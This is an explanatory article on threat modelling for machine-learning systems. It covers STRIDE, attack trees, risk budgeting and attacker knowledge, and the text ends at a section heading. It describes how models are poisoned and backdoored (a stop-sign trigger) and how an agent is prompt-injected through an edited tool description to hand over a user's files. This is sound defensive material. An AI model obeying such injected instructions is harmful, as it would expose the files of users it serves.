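# Threat modelling for choosing machine-learning defences against poisoning and other attacks

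## What a threat model is and why machine learning needs its own

Threat modelling means asking, before an attack happens, who might attack a system, what could go wrong and what to do about it. The result is a threat model, a written statement of the possible attackers, what they want, know and can change, and what harm would follow. The practice grew up around ordinary software, much of it at Microsoft from about 1999, and it usually begins with a drawing of the system. The *Threat Modeling Manifesto* defines it as analysing representations of a system for security and privacy concerns.

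A machine-learning system learns part of its behaviour from data, which opens it to attacks that a threat model for ordinary software would not cover. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,000 papers on these attacks posted between 2021 and July 2024. A team running such a system might find dozens of defences in these papers but have the money and staff for only three or four. Ranking the defences by the risk each removes per unit of cost makes the best use of a limited budget.

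### From training data to a running system

In ordinary software, programmers write the rules, whereas in machine learning they write a procedure that infers the rules from examples. To build a spam filter, for instance, a team collects old emails, and people label each one as spam or legitimate. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (a long list of numbers, also called weights) until the model's answers match the labels on most of the emails. The team then tests the model on emails it held back from training. Once deployed, the model scores new, unlabelled emails as they arrive. Because spam changes, the team retrains the model every few weeks on fresh messages, including ones that users have reported as junk, so users' reports become training data.

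*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) points out that developers never edit a model's rules directly. They change the rules by changing the data, the settings and the training process, and an attacker can do the same. A spammer with enough accounts and a report button may still be able to shift what the spam filter counts as spam, even if every line of its code is correct and every server is up to date.

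Teams also use datasets and ready-made models from outside suppliers, because training a large model from scratch is very expensive, and they often can't see how the suppliers produced them. Of the 271 practitioners surveyed in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), 48.1% said they fine-tuned third-party models, meaning that they trained them further on their own data. Two years later, Vassilev and colleagues described reliance on such models as still increasing.

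The model is only one part of the system an attacker faces. The spam filter works alongside code that collects the mail, preprocessing that strips out formatting and turns text into numbers, a decision rule that sends anything above a certain score to the junk folder, and people who review doubtful cases. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) described how Facebook's spam defence worked at the time. One layer checked whether a script had produced the action, another whether the account had legitimately obtained permission to post, and a third whether it behaved like a normal user. Only then did a classifier examine the content, and this last layer contained most of the deep-learning models of the kind that research papers attack. A blocked spammer usually could not tell which layer had blocked them.

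Having more parts also gives an attacker more targets. The same paper describes an attack on image recognition that exploited the preprocessing step, which turned one picture into another. The model labelled the altered picture correctly, so a defence that improved only the model would not have helped.

### Six attacks

Poisoning means changing a model's training data, or the model itself before use, so that the trained model serves the attacker. The usual example, though its details are uncertain, is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users steered into posting racist messages in 2016. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) describes Tay as a model that learned on the fly. But *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, says that Microsoft did not retrain a full model at every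 message, and emphasises the lack of any process for checking data quality.

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, a road-sign classifier might read every sign correctly except a stop sign with a small yellow sticker, which it reads as a speed limit. Ordinary testing would miss this because the test images don't include the sticker. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, but can also do so without touching the data. *AI Threats*, a book chapter from No Starch Press, lists tampering with the trained model file on its way to the live server as another way in.

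In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that the model gets it wrong, without changing the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues cite a New Jersey man who, according to US prosecutors, wore wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face-recognition service ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

Model extraction means copying a model's function by querying it and training another model on its answers. A competitor could send many thousands of sentences to a paid translation service and train a rival model on the sentences and their translations. Membership inference means using a model's outputs to work out whether a given record was in its training data. If a hospital trains a model on patients with one disease, someone who already has a neighbour's record could run it through the model. If the model gives an unusually confident prediction, that person has probably learned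 the neighbour's diagnosis.

Finally, prompt injection is placing instructions in text that a language model will read, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its operator. AI agents (language models that can act through software tools) read a short description of each tool as part of their input. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe an attacker who can edit one of these descriptions. The attacker cannot rewrite the rest of the agent's input, but adding a line that asks for the user's files may be enough to obtain them.

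These names overlap. In general security work, as Apruzzese and colleagues note, "evasion" means getting past a detector by any route. Someone who plants a backdoor in a malware scanner, for example, is poisoning it in order to evade it. In machine-learning research, "evasion" covers only changes to the input of a trained model.

### Families of defence

A defence is any measure that lowers the chance or the harm of an attack, whether it changes the model or something around it. Most fall into one of seven families:

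- Data provenance and signing: recording where each dataset and model came from, and attaching a cryptographic signature that exposes later changes.
- Data filtering: removing suspicious or poor examples before training.
- Robust training: training a model so that small hostile changes to its inputs seldom change its answer, usually at some cost in ordinary accuracy.
- Privacy-preserving training: limiting, typically with added noise, how much the model can reveal about any single record.
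- Access and rate limits: restricting who can query the model, how often, and how much detail comes back.
- Monitoring and audit: logging inputs, outputs and changes, and having someone look at the logs.
- Rollback: keeping old versions of the data and the model so that the team can return to one from before the attack.

In 2023, Raff and colleagues criticised a 2022 survey of poisoning attacks by Wang and colleagues for overlooking signing, an old and well-understood tool. The criticism is fair, but a signature shows only that nobody has altered the data since it was signed. If an attacker poisons the data at the source, before it is signed, its signature will still be valid.

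### Two meanings of "threat model"

A cryptographer asked for a threat model may give "a network attacker" as a complete answer, while a product security team may hand over diagrams, lists of threats and tables of countermeasures. Shostack writes in *Who Are “We”?* that both usages are established and that the short answer is the older one.

Machine-learning papers nearly always mean the short one. *Security-First AI*, for instance, *Security-First AI* (2025) in full, defines a threat model as the assumptions about an adversary's capabilities, goals and access. In a paper on evasion these can fit on one line. Write *x* for the input, *f* for the model, *y* for the correct answer and *A* for the attacker's alteration. The attacker wins if

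*f*(*A*(*x*)) ≠ *y*, while ‖*A*(*x*) − *x*‖ ≤ ε.

In words, the model gets the altered input wrong, and the alteration is no bigger than some small limit ε. The paper also states whether the attacker knows everything about the model ("white-box") or only what queries reveal ("black-box"). Specifying these conditions lets research groups compare their results. The definition leaves out who would mount the attack, what they would gain, and how they would get the knowledge. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) was already calling this the field's "standard" threat model, and found it unclear how it applied to real deployments.

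The engineering meaning is a process, and most current versions of it rest on four questions that Adam Shostack worked out between 2006 and 2014:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. How will we deal with it?
4. Did we do a good job?

The opening question used to be "What are you building?", the wording in Packt's *How To Use This Book*, from Shostack's 2014 textbook. In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) explains that "building" was changed to "working on" because "building" leads a team to go over the whole product, including finished parts, while "working on" focuses the team on the parts it can still change easily.

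For the spam filter, the team might answer as follows. It is working on the monthly retraining, so it draws the path from the report button to the training set. The threat is that spammers open accounts and mark their own messages as legitimate. Methods such as STRIDE and attack trees help a team find threats it would not have thought of. Shostack lists four ways to respond to a risk. The team could mitigate it by capping how many reports from one account enter training, eliminate it by no longer training on user reports, accept it, or transfer it by buying the filter from a supplier whose contract covers the damage. If it chooses the cap, it checks some months later whether the cap caught anything. The Manifesto calls only for a "good enough" job at this point, and W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide*, written for people who draft web standards, also states that listing every possible problem is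 not the aim.

The attacker assumptions in research papers belong in the answer to "what can go wrong?". A paper can simply assume an attacker, but a threat model needs a reason to think that this system has such an attacker.

### Paying for the wrong attacker

Teams make mistakes when they treat a paper's assumptions as a description of their own situation. For example, a company might run a network intrusion detection system, which flags hostile traffic. Its engineers read about a robust model that withstands white-box attack. The attacker in the paper computes gradients, which measure how much the model's output changes with each small change to the input, and uses them to alter the input in the most damaging direction. The paper tests the model fairly and gets a good result. When asked for a threat model, the engineers copy the paper's, and the company pays for robust training.

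However, outsiders cannot read the weights of a deployed intrusion detector, and its operators do not open it to outside queries. Network traffic must also follow protocol rules, which leaves little room for arbitrary small changes. For these reasons, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that most defences against gradient attacks in this field require substantial resources for little benefit. Meanwhile, nobody at the company has asked how traffic gets into next month's training set.

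The survey by Grosse and colleagues gives some idea of how often the assumptions fail to fit. Only 4.1% of the practitioners gave third parties the access that white-box evasion needs, 34.6% gave the access that black-box evasion needs, and 6.6% said outsiders could access their training data. The answers date from spring and summer 2023, and a quarter of the respondents left at least one access question blank. The figures cover only access that a company grants, so they exclude access gained by thieves or disloyal employees. They also understate the exposure of training data, because an attacker can tamper with public data before anyone collects it, and fewer than half of those who kept their training data closed said they used no public sources.

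Researchers still have good reason to assume the worst, because many defences have passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks. Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box testing as a way to see how a system performs against a worst-case adversary. A determined attacker also does not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes one who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best.

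But a test can be too harsh in how much it assumes the attacker knows about the model, and too mild in how much it lets the attacker change. Apruzzese and colleagues went through 4,600 web pages that had left a commercial phishing detector uncertain, and stopped once they had found 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. The phishers had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, or left out the company's name. None of this requires any knowledge of the model, and much of it goes well beyond a small limit ε. A robust model that passed the standard test would have come with no assurance against a cropped logo.

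### Risk, residual risk and the budget

Risk is the likelihood of an attack multiplied by the harm it would do. Raff and colleagues call this product risk exposure. Residual risk is the risk that remains once a defence is in place, which matches NIST's glossary definition. A team can use these two terms to compare different kinds of defence. The spam-filter figures below are invented.

| | Cap on user reports | Robust training |
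|---|---|---|
| Threat | Poisoning through the report button | Evasion by disguised spam |
| Chance in a year, undefended | 20% | 50% |
| Harm (dollars) | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Risk per year (dollars) | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance in a year, defended | 5% | 40% |
| Residual risk per year (dollars) | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Cost of the defence per year (dollars) | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| Risk removed per dollar spent | 5.00 | 0.10 |

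Evasion is the more likely attack here, but the cap is still by far the better purchase. Robust training costs 20,000 dollars and removes 2,000 dollars of risk, so at these figures it isn't worth buying even if the team has money to spare. The percentages are the least certain part of any such table, and a different guess about how well robust training works against disguised spam would change the answer.

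Defences against the same threat also reduce each other's value. Suppose the team considers a data filter that halves the chance of poisoning and would, on its own, remove 10,000 dollars of risk a year. Once the cap is in place, only 5,000 dollars of poisoning risk is left, so the filter removes just 2,500 and the team has to redo its ranking.

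## Finding the threats to a particular system

Suppose an online shop uses a model to decide which customer reviews appear at the top of each product page. The model scores every review for how genuine and useful it looks. The shop retrains it each week on the latest reviews, the "helpful" votes on them and the verdicts of a few paid labellers. A seller with a poor product would like fake reviews of it to appear first. The shop has to find that threat, and the less obvious ones, before it can rank the threats.

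### Drawing the shop's system

Most teams draw a data-flow diagram, which shows where data enters a system, what happens to it and where it is stored. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) describes the diagram's four kinds of element. A process is any running code that transforms data, and a data store is a file or database. An external entity is a person or code outside the team's control. Data flows are the arrows that connect the other three.

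The shop starts with the external entities: its customers (including sellers posing as customers), the labellers, and the company that supplies the pretrained language model used to build the ranking model. It adds its own staff, because it can't fully control what a person does with a login. It then adds three processes (a service that takes in reviews, the weekly training job, and the service that ranks reviews for each page) and two data stores, one for reviews and one for finished models. Finally, the team draws the arrows and marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one.

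| | From | To | What it carries | Trust boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customers | Review intake | Reviews and votes | Yes |
| 2 | Review intake | Review database | Reviews and votes | No |
| 3 | Review database | Labellers | A sample of reviews | No |
| 4 | Labellers | Review database | Verdicts, genuine or fake | Yes |
| 5 | Model supplier | Weekly training | Pretrained language model | Yes |
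| 6 | Review database | Weekly training | The week's examples | No |
| 7 | Weekly training | Model store | The new model | No |
| 8 | Staff | Ranking service | Settings and pinned reviews | Yes |
| 9 | Model store | Ranking service | The current model | No |
| 10 | Review database | Ranking service | Reviews to score | No |
| 11 | Ranking service | Customers | Reviews in order | No |

All the data in flow 6 came in through flows 1 and 4. If nobody checked it at those crossings, the training job is in effect reading data directly from strangers, even though flow 6 looks like the safest flow in the diagram because it runs from the shop's own database to its own training job.

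### STRIDE, letter by letter

Once the diagram is done, the team asks what could go wrong with each part. STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced at Microsoft, lists six kinds of threat to consider. *TRACE* (2026), which surveys existing methods before proposing a new one, explains that each kind of threat violates a property the system should have.

| Threat | Meaning | Property violated | In the review system |
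|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Passing as another user or program | Authentication | A seller takes over dormant customer accounts and votes from them |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Integrity | Someone flips labels in the database the night before training |
| Repudiation | Being able to deny an action | Non-repudiation | A labeller passes fake reviews, and the shop keeps no record of who set which label |
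| Information disclosure | Obtaining private information | Confidentiality | The ranking service returns exact scores, which a rival uses to copy the model |
| Denial of service | Making something unavailable to its users | Availability | A flood of junk reviews stops the weekly training from finishing |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining access that is normally protected | Authorisation | The supplier's model file contains code that runs on the training server |

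The shop's diagram has 20 elements (four external entities, three processes, two stores and eleven flows), so asking all six questions of each would take 120 checks. Most teams use a shortcut called STRIDE-per-element. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, give the usual mapping: spoofing and repudiation for external entities; tampering, disclosure and denial of service for flows and stores; all six for processes. For the shop that comes to

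4 × 2 + 11 × 3 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 6 = 65 checks.

One of the 65 is tampering on flow 4, which means changing the labellers' verdicts on the way in. If the labellers email a spreadsheet each Friday, anyone who gets into that mailbox could do this. The team writes the threat down, judges its likelihood and harm, and plans a countermeasure. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) adds a step that is easy to skip, recording the residual risk of every threat the team decides to accept.

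A check may produce several threats or none, and on a larger diagram the list soon becomes too long to manage. *TRACE* calls this "threat explosion" and notes that STRIDE doesn't include a way to rank threats. DREAD, the companion scoring system to STRIDE, fell out of use because its scores were too subjective.

### What the six letters leave out

The seller with the poor product doesn't need any of the tricks in the table. Like the spammer with a report button, the seller can post a fake review through the ordinary form. A team checking the review database for tampering may note that only the intake service can write there, and mark the threat as dealt with. In a system that learns from its users, an authorised action can be the attack, but according to *TRACE*, STRIDE's categories do not cover who the actor is or whether the action was authorised.

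Going through the elements one at a time also tends to hide threats that arise between them, a caveat that *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* reports from a STRIDE analysis of an electricity-grid testbed. The shop has a threat of this kind that no single arrow in the diagram shows. People read the reviews near the top of the page more, so those reviews collect more votes, and the votes are training data. A fake review that reaches the top for one week can therefore help train the model that ranks it the next week.

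To deal with the authorised attacker, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, tell teams to start by assuming that an attacker has already compromised both the training data and whoever provides it. Microsoft still publishes this guidance in its November 2019 version. In one example, a company trains a model on oil-futures prices from a well-known, trusted website. An attacker who breaks into the website can then poison the model at will, even though nothing has changed on the company's side.

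Under this assumption, the shop has to treat flows 4 and 5 as possible routes for an attack. The assumption also changes the questions to ask. Marshall and colleagues ask how a team would know that someone had tampered with its data, whether it could trace a bad record to the moment it came in, and whether it could quarantine the bad records and retrain from an earlier version. A shop that overwrites its review database every week would have to answer no to the last question, but it would discover the problem before an attack. These questions remain more useful than the guidance's lists of defences, which rest on research from 2019 and earlier.

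Two academic methods go further and rebuild the procedure around machine learning. Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI (2022) starts from assets. For each one, such as the labels or the trained model, the team asks how it could fail and what would follow, a technique engineers call failure modes and effects analysis, and then matches each failure to a STRIDE letter. Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024), in *ADMIn*, argue that this suits the people who build a system better than the organisations that buy one. Their own method starts from attacks, which they group into attacks on the dataset, the model and the inputs. It has five steps:

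1. Take a standard diagram of how teams develop AI software, from gathering requirements to deployment.
2. Delete the parts that this system does not use.
3. Add any parts that the diagram lacks.
4. Go through the processes in order and attach every attack from the list that could apply.
5. If it helps, match the attacks to STRIDE.

Kumar and colleagues tried this with the developers of two image-recognition systems in use. The first was an app that identifies New Zealand plants and animals from a photograph. Its code and data were public, so there was nothing to steal. People generally trust the source of its images, but an attacker who got into that source could poison the app. The other system finds potholes and other road defects. Theft was a threat because its training images were private, and poisoning was a threat because the images came from customers whom the developers could not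 fully vouch for. The developers ruled out interception of the data because they trusted their cloud provider, and flooding because only known clients could reach the system.

So the method gives different lists of threats for different systems, as it should. The paper reports no independent list to compare them with, so we can't tell whether they were complete. Worryingly, both teams deleted the box for evaluating the model after deployment, because neither of them did it. That left nothing to attach a threat to, yet a team that never checks its live model is unlikely to notice that someone has poisoned it. After step 2, a team using ADMIn could usefully ask whether anything it has just deleted should exist.

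The methods also classify the same threat differently. ADMIn treats evasion as spoofing, while Marshall and colleagues say its nearest traditional parallel is usually elevation of privilege, since the attacker "is now in control of your model". A team can waste time debating the right category, but the categories are meant to prompt the search, and it matters little which one led to a threat once it is on the list.

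### Two catalogues to check against

After working through its own diagram, a team can compare the threats it found with those others have collected. The NIST taxonomy is the standard reference for terms. Its current edition, AI 100-2 E2025, came out in March 2025. NIST posted a corrected file that April, and since June 2025 the report's page has noted one more error to fix. The OECD's catalogue of AI policies still listed this edition in May 2026.

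The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The stage is the most useful of these for the shop. The same seller might post a hundred fake reviews to poison next week's model and one carefully worded review to evade this week's model. A filter on the training data would not stop the single review.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. It is organised by tactics (what the attacker is trying to achieve at each step) and techniques (the ways of achieving it), and also includes case studies and countermeasures. ATLAS grows quickly, so counts soon go out of date. The data release described in MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies, while Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security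 vendor's guide to a later release, lists 16 tactics and 84 techniques. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and that one project with industry helped to develop, update and expand it with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. A team should record in its threat model which version it used, and check for a newer one when it next revises the document.

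ATLAS now also grades each technique by the evidence for its use. The lowest grade, "feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A filter on the website separates emerging techniques from mature ones, and a team with one security engineer can reasonably use it to shorten the list, at least on a first pass.

Neither catalogue is complete. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) collected 93 threats in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*: 26 from incidents in ATLAS, 12 from a separate database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers. They report that ATLAS did not cover several of these, including the copying of commercial language models through their paid interfaces. A language model did much of the extraction, and monthly ATLAS releases may have closed some of the gaps since. Teams must also work out which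 catalogue entries apply to their own system, though the OWASP AI Exchange, a community guide to AI security, has a decision tree for narrowing them down.

### The cheapest way in

An attack tree shows how threats relate to one another, which a list does not. The team writes the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below, each of which can have branches of its own. Where any one branch is enough, an attacker who wants to save money takes the cheapest, so the cost of the node is the minimum of its branches' costs. Where the attacker needs all the branches, the cost of the node is their sum.

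Here is a tree for the shop. All the prices are invented.

- Goal: get a fake review to the top of the page
  - Steal a staff login and pin the review by hand: $200
  - Craft an evasive review that the current model overrates: $300
  - Poison next week's model with fake reviews: $1,000
    - buy old accounts that look genuine ($600), *and*
    - write the reviews and cast the votes ($400)
  - Bribe a labeller: $5,000

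The seller's cheapest path is to steal a login for $200. Robust training, which the shop's data scientists might propose, would raise the cost of an evasive review tenfold, from $300 to $3,000, but the seller could still steal a login for $200. Securing the logins, for example with hardware keys, would raise the cost of that path to $4,000.

| Defences in place | Stolen login | Evasive review | Poisoning | Bribery | Cheapest path |
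|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $300 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $200 |
| Robust training | $200 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $200 |
| Secured logins | $4,000 | $300 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $300 |
| Both | $4,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |

Robust training adds nothing to the cost of the cheapest path if the shop buys it alone, but adds $700 if the logins are already secure. Securing the logins adds $100 alone and $800 on top of robust training. The value of each defence therefore depends on which others are in place. These two defences are on different paths and make each other more valuable, whereas the two in the spam filter example addressed the same threat and made each other less valuable.

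The difference can decide whether an attack happens. If the top spot is worth $800 to the seller, the shop needs both defences, because either one alone leaves a profitable attack. If it is worth $2,000, the seller can still profit from poisoning after the shop has bought both. The next defence to buy is then one for the training data, which can raise the cost of the cheapest attack by at most another $2,000, because at $3,000 evasion becomes the cheapest again.

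The prices are the obvious weak point, since a team will seldom know what a stolen login costs, and the price differs between attackers. A moderator with a grudge already has a login, so they pay nothing for it and hardware keys won't stop them. A more serious weakness is that the search for threats may have missed a path. If there were a fifth way in at $150, every figure in the last column of the table would be $150, and neither defence would raise the cost for an attacker who knew of it.

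### How many threats people find

Scandariato and colleagues studied how well teams find threats with STRIDE. Over two years, 41 master's students in computer science, working in ten teams, applied the method to an online newspaper-publishing system. The students had lectures on the method and about 50 pages of documentation. Two security experts then compared each team's report with the threats from a standard catalogue that applied to the system.

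The teams spent 25.1 hours on average. About four in five of the threats they reported were correct (a precision of 0.81), but the average team found 21 threats and missed 39 (a recall of 0.36). One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. The number found did not correlate with the hours spent. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system with some security built in. They took almost three times as long, and their recall was 0.31.

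This descriptive study gives a rough idea of how much effort STRIDE takes and how much beginners miss. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether STRIDE works better or worse than an afternoon of informal discussion. There is some sign that STRIDE helps. Before the analysis, the third-year teams had assumed that some kind of login existed, and afterwards they specified secure channels and sessions that time out. But people notice more whenever they look at a system a second time. The recall figure also depends on a catalogue written for ordinary software. Fake reviews posted through the proper form might not have counted as a threat, so the true share of threats found could be lower for a machine-learning system.

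Experiments comparing threat-modelling methods have mostly measured only part of how well the methods work. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared checking by element with checking by interaction, but measured only productivity and precision. It therefore can't show which variant misses fewer threats, which is what a team choosing between them most needs to know. Scandariato and colleagues describe an experiment with 63 students which suggested that people find more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases (written stories of how someone could abuse a feature), but nobody checked whether the extra threats were correct.

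In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 98 students in two countries a list of real and made-up threats and asked them to identify the real ones. Students who also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between components, thought the data-flow diagram was useful, but it made no significant difference to how well they did. Because the students judged a finished list, the study does not show whether drawing a data-flow diagram helps a team find threats. It does suggest that a team with good sequence diagrams does not need to draw data-flow diagrams as well just to review its list.

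### Handing the search to a language model

Working through 65 checks is a repetitive task that suits a language model. Several groups have tested this, and their results seem at first to conflict.

Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, ran six such tools on two applications that use biometric login and compared the resulting 56 threat models with lists by human novices and experts. The tools did poorly, especially on the threats that experts had found. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, got a much better result from their own tool, built on GPT-5. They used two applications that other people had deliberately filled with security holes, 70 in all. The threats their tool identified covered 65 of the holes, while those from Microsoft's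 Threat Modeling Tool, which works through STRIDE from a fixed library, covered 39.

Part of the gap comes from vulnerabilities that Microsoft's older tool was never built to find. One of the applications was a bank with an AI customer-support assistant, and Microsoft's tool missed all ten of the assistant's vulnerabilities. Without those ten, the new tool covered 48 of the bank's remaining 53 vulnerabilities, and Microsoft's covered 35. The figure of 65 also combines two runs with extra documentation. Given only the diagram, the new tool covered 46 of the bank's full 63 vulnerabilities, against 35 for Microsoft's.

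The two studies measured different things. Mollaeefar and colleagues used software to match each threat by meaning to a human's list, so a valid threat missing from that list would count for little. Adamov and colleagues used holes known to exist, which is a firmer standard, but they did not count false alarms, so a tool that listed a thousand threats would have scored very well and been useless to the shop. They were also testing their own tool, on public applications that may have been in GPT-5's training data, although they changed the names to reduce that risk. The studies suggest that a language model is good at covering known kinds of weakness, but they do not show how many false threats a person would then have to remove. Mollaeefar and colleagues attributed differences between tools about equally to the prompts and to the reasoning ability of the underlying model, so tools built on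 current models should do better than either study found.

*LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) had language models of that time sort threats to a 5G network by STRIDE. Almost all of them classed eavesdropping on one internal link only as information disclosure, and missed the spoofing and tampering that it makes possible. The equivalent mistake for the shop would be to note that a stranger could read the training data without asking what the stranger might then write to it.

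A randomised trial with people would be more conclusive than any of these. *Beyond Automation* (2026) ran one on the related task of penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. It paired 40 participants by experience, assigned one of each pair at random to work with a language model, and had two experts score every finding independently. The same design would work for threat modelling, with the shop's diagram in place of the test network.

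In the meantime, a team can take advantage of the variation in results by combining several searches. Two runs of the same tool on the bank covered 54 and 52 holes, and their merged list covered 58. Student teams with the same training found between eight and 53 threats. If two people and a language model search the shop's diagram separately before comparing notes, the merged list will probably be longer than any of the three individual lists, and the team can use its meeting to delete entries.

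## What the attacker can know, reach and change

A threat matters only if somebody can carry it out. Flipping labels in the database the night before training is a serious threat if forty contractors share the database password, and a much smaller one if two engineers have it. So for each threat on its list, the shop has to describe an attacker, especially what that attacker can reach.

### Goal, knowledge, capability and strategy

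Research papers usually describe an attacker in four parts. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) gives an early full version, written for models that separate legitimate inputs from malicious ones:

- Goal: whether the attacker wants wrong answers, an unusable system or private information, and whether any victim will do or only a particular one.
- Knowledge: what the attacker knows about the training data, the features (the properties of an input that the model looks at, such as which words an email contains), the learning algorithm and the trained parameters, and what feedback the system gives.
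- Capability: whether the attacker can change training data, live inputs or both, how many examples, and which features of them.
- Strategy: the changes that best serve the goal, given that knowledge and capability.

The seller from the online shop wants one fake review at the top of one page. They know that votes affect the order of the reviews, and they can see that order, but they have never seen the model. They can post and vote from 50 accounts but can't change the labels. Their best strategy is probably to post from all 50 accounts in one week and vote the reviews up. If the shop ignores votes from new accounts, the seller will need a different strategy to reach the same goal.

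The paper assumes that attackers act rationally, so a team that has written down the first three parts can work out the fourth and simulate it. To do this, the team turns capability into a number. Let *a* be the share of the examples in one class, such as reviews labelled genuine, that the attacker controls. The data the model sees for that class is then a mixture:

*p*(*x*) = (1 − *a*) × *p*_clean(*x*) + *a* × *p*_attack(*x*)

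Suppose 5,000 reviews labelled genuine enter training each week and 50 of them are the seller's. Then *a* is 1%. The team can mix 50 invented fakes with 4,950 real reviews, train a test model, and see where the seller's product ends up. Repeating this at 2% and 5% shows roughly how many accounts the seller would need. The same formula covers evasion. In the paper's spam example, the attacker disguises every spam message sent to the live filter and none in the training data, so *a* is 100% for live spam and 0% for training spam.

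### What "white-box" and "black-box" leave unclear

Many papers describe the attacker's knowledge only as "white-box" or "black-box". Apruzzese and colleagues collected definitions of these terms from papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that the definitions contradicted each other. Co and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the model's architecture, parameters and training data, while the white-box attacker in a paper by Shan and colleagues does not have the training data. Hui and colleagues described nearly the same attacker as Shan and colleagues, but called it "gray-box".

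"Black-box" is also used inconsistently. Co and colleagues used it for an attacker who knows nothing about the model and has no similar data to practise on, while Suya and colleagues used it for one who already has models trained for the same task. Suya and colleagues also wrote, in a single sentence, that this attacker has no access to the target model and has API access to it, which allows the attacker to send it queries.

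If two suppliers each report that their filter stops 90% of black-box attacks, a buyer can't tell whether the filters were tested against the same kind of attacker. One may have been tested against attackers who were guessing blindly, and the other against attackers who had practised on a close copy of the target.

The current NIST taxonomy (2025) still uses "gray-box" and "white-box" inconsistently, despite earlier criticism. It defines an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data as gray-box. In its section on evasion, however, a white-box attacker needs to know only the architecture and parameters, so the same attacker counts as white-box.

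Even with agreed definitions, "white-box" and "black-box" would describe the wrong thing, because "the box" in papers nearly always means the model, and an attacker has to deal with the whole system. An attacker who knows every weight but nothing about the preprocessing has only limited knowledge of that system. The terms also leave out what the attacker can change.

Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping them. A threat model should instead state, for every component, whether the attacker's knowledge of it is perfect, limited or zero, and whether the attacker can read it, query it or write to it. It should also state exactly what a query returns. If the shop's ranking service returned exact scores, a seller could change one word at a time and keep whatever raised the score. If it returned only the order of the reviews, the seller would learn nothing from a change until two reviews swapped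 places.

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* and *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, had already split the attacker's knowledge by component, but their lists cover only the model and its data. The newer proposal adds the rest of the system and the kind of access the attacker has.

### Access in the shop, component by component

The result for the shop is a table with one row for each possible attacker. Anyone can open a customer account, so everyone has at least the seller's access.

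| | Reviews and votes | Labels | Pretrained language model | Ranking model's weights | Ranking service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Read all, write own | None | None | None | Query, sees order only |
| Paid labeller | Read all, write own | Write own verdicts | None | None | Query, sees order only |
| Model supplier | Read all, write own | None | Read and write | None | Query, sees order only |
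| Moderator | Read all, write own | None | None | None | Query, and write settings and pinned reviews |

The seller, the labeller and the moderator are all black-box attackers, since none of them can read a model. But the labeller can mark a fake review as genuine, and the moderator can pin one to the top without involving the model. Robust training would help only against people who disguise a review to fool the ranking service, so it would not stop the labeller's verdicts or the moderator's pins.

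"None" in the weights column describes what an attacker knows at the start, because an attacker who can query the model can learn about it. *Wild Patterns* describes attackers who train a surrogate, a model of their own that imitates the target, and then check whether inputs that fool the surrogate also fool the target. A seller who recorded the shop's rankings for a few months could try this.

Apruzzese and colleagues advise assuming that attackers are experts in the general field, however little they know about the particular system. In a 2021 competition they analysed, contestants had to disguise ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would miss them. The contestants knew only that the detectors read a page's HTML code and returned a probability of phishing. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using between 320 and 9,982 queries each, and the winners relied on their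 expertise in HTML.

### A spammer who has the classifier

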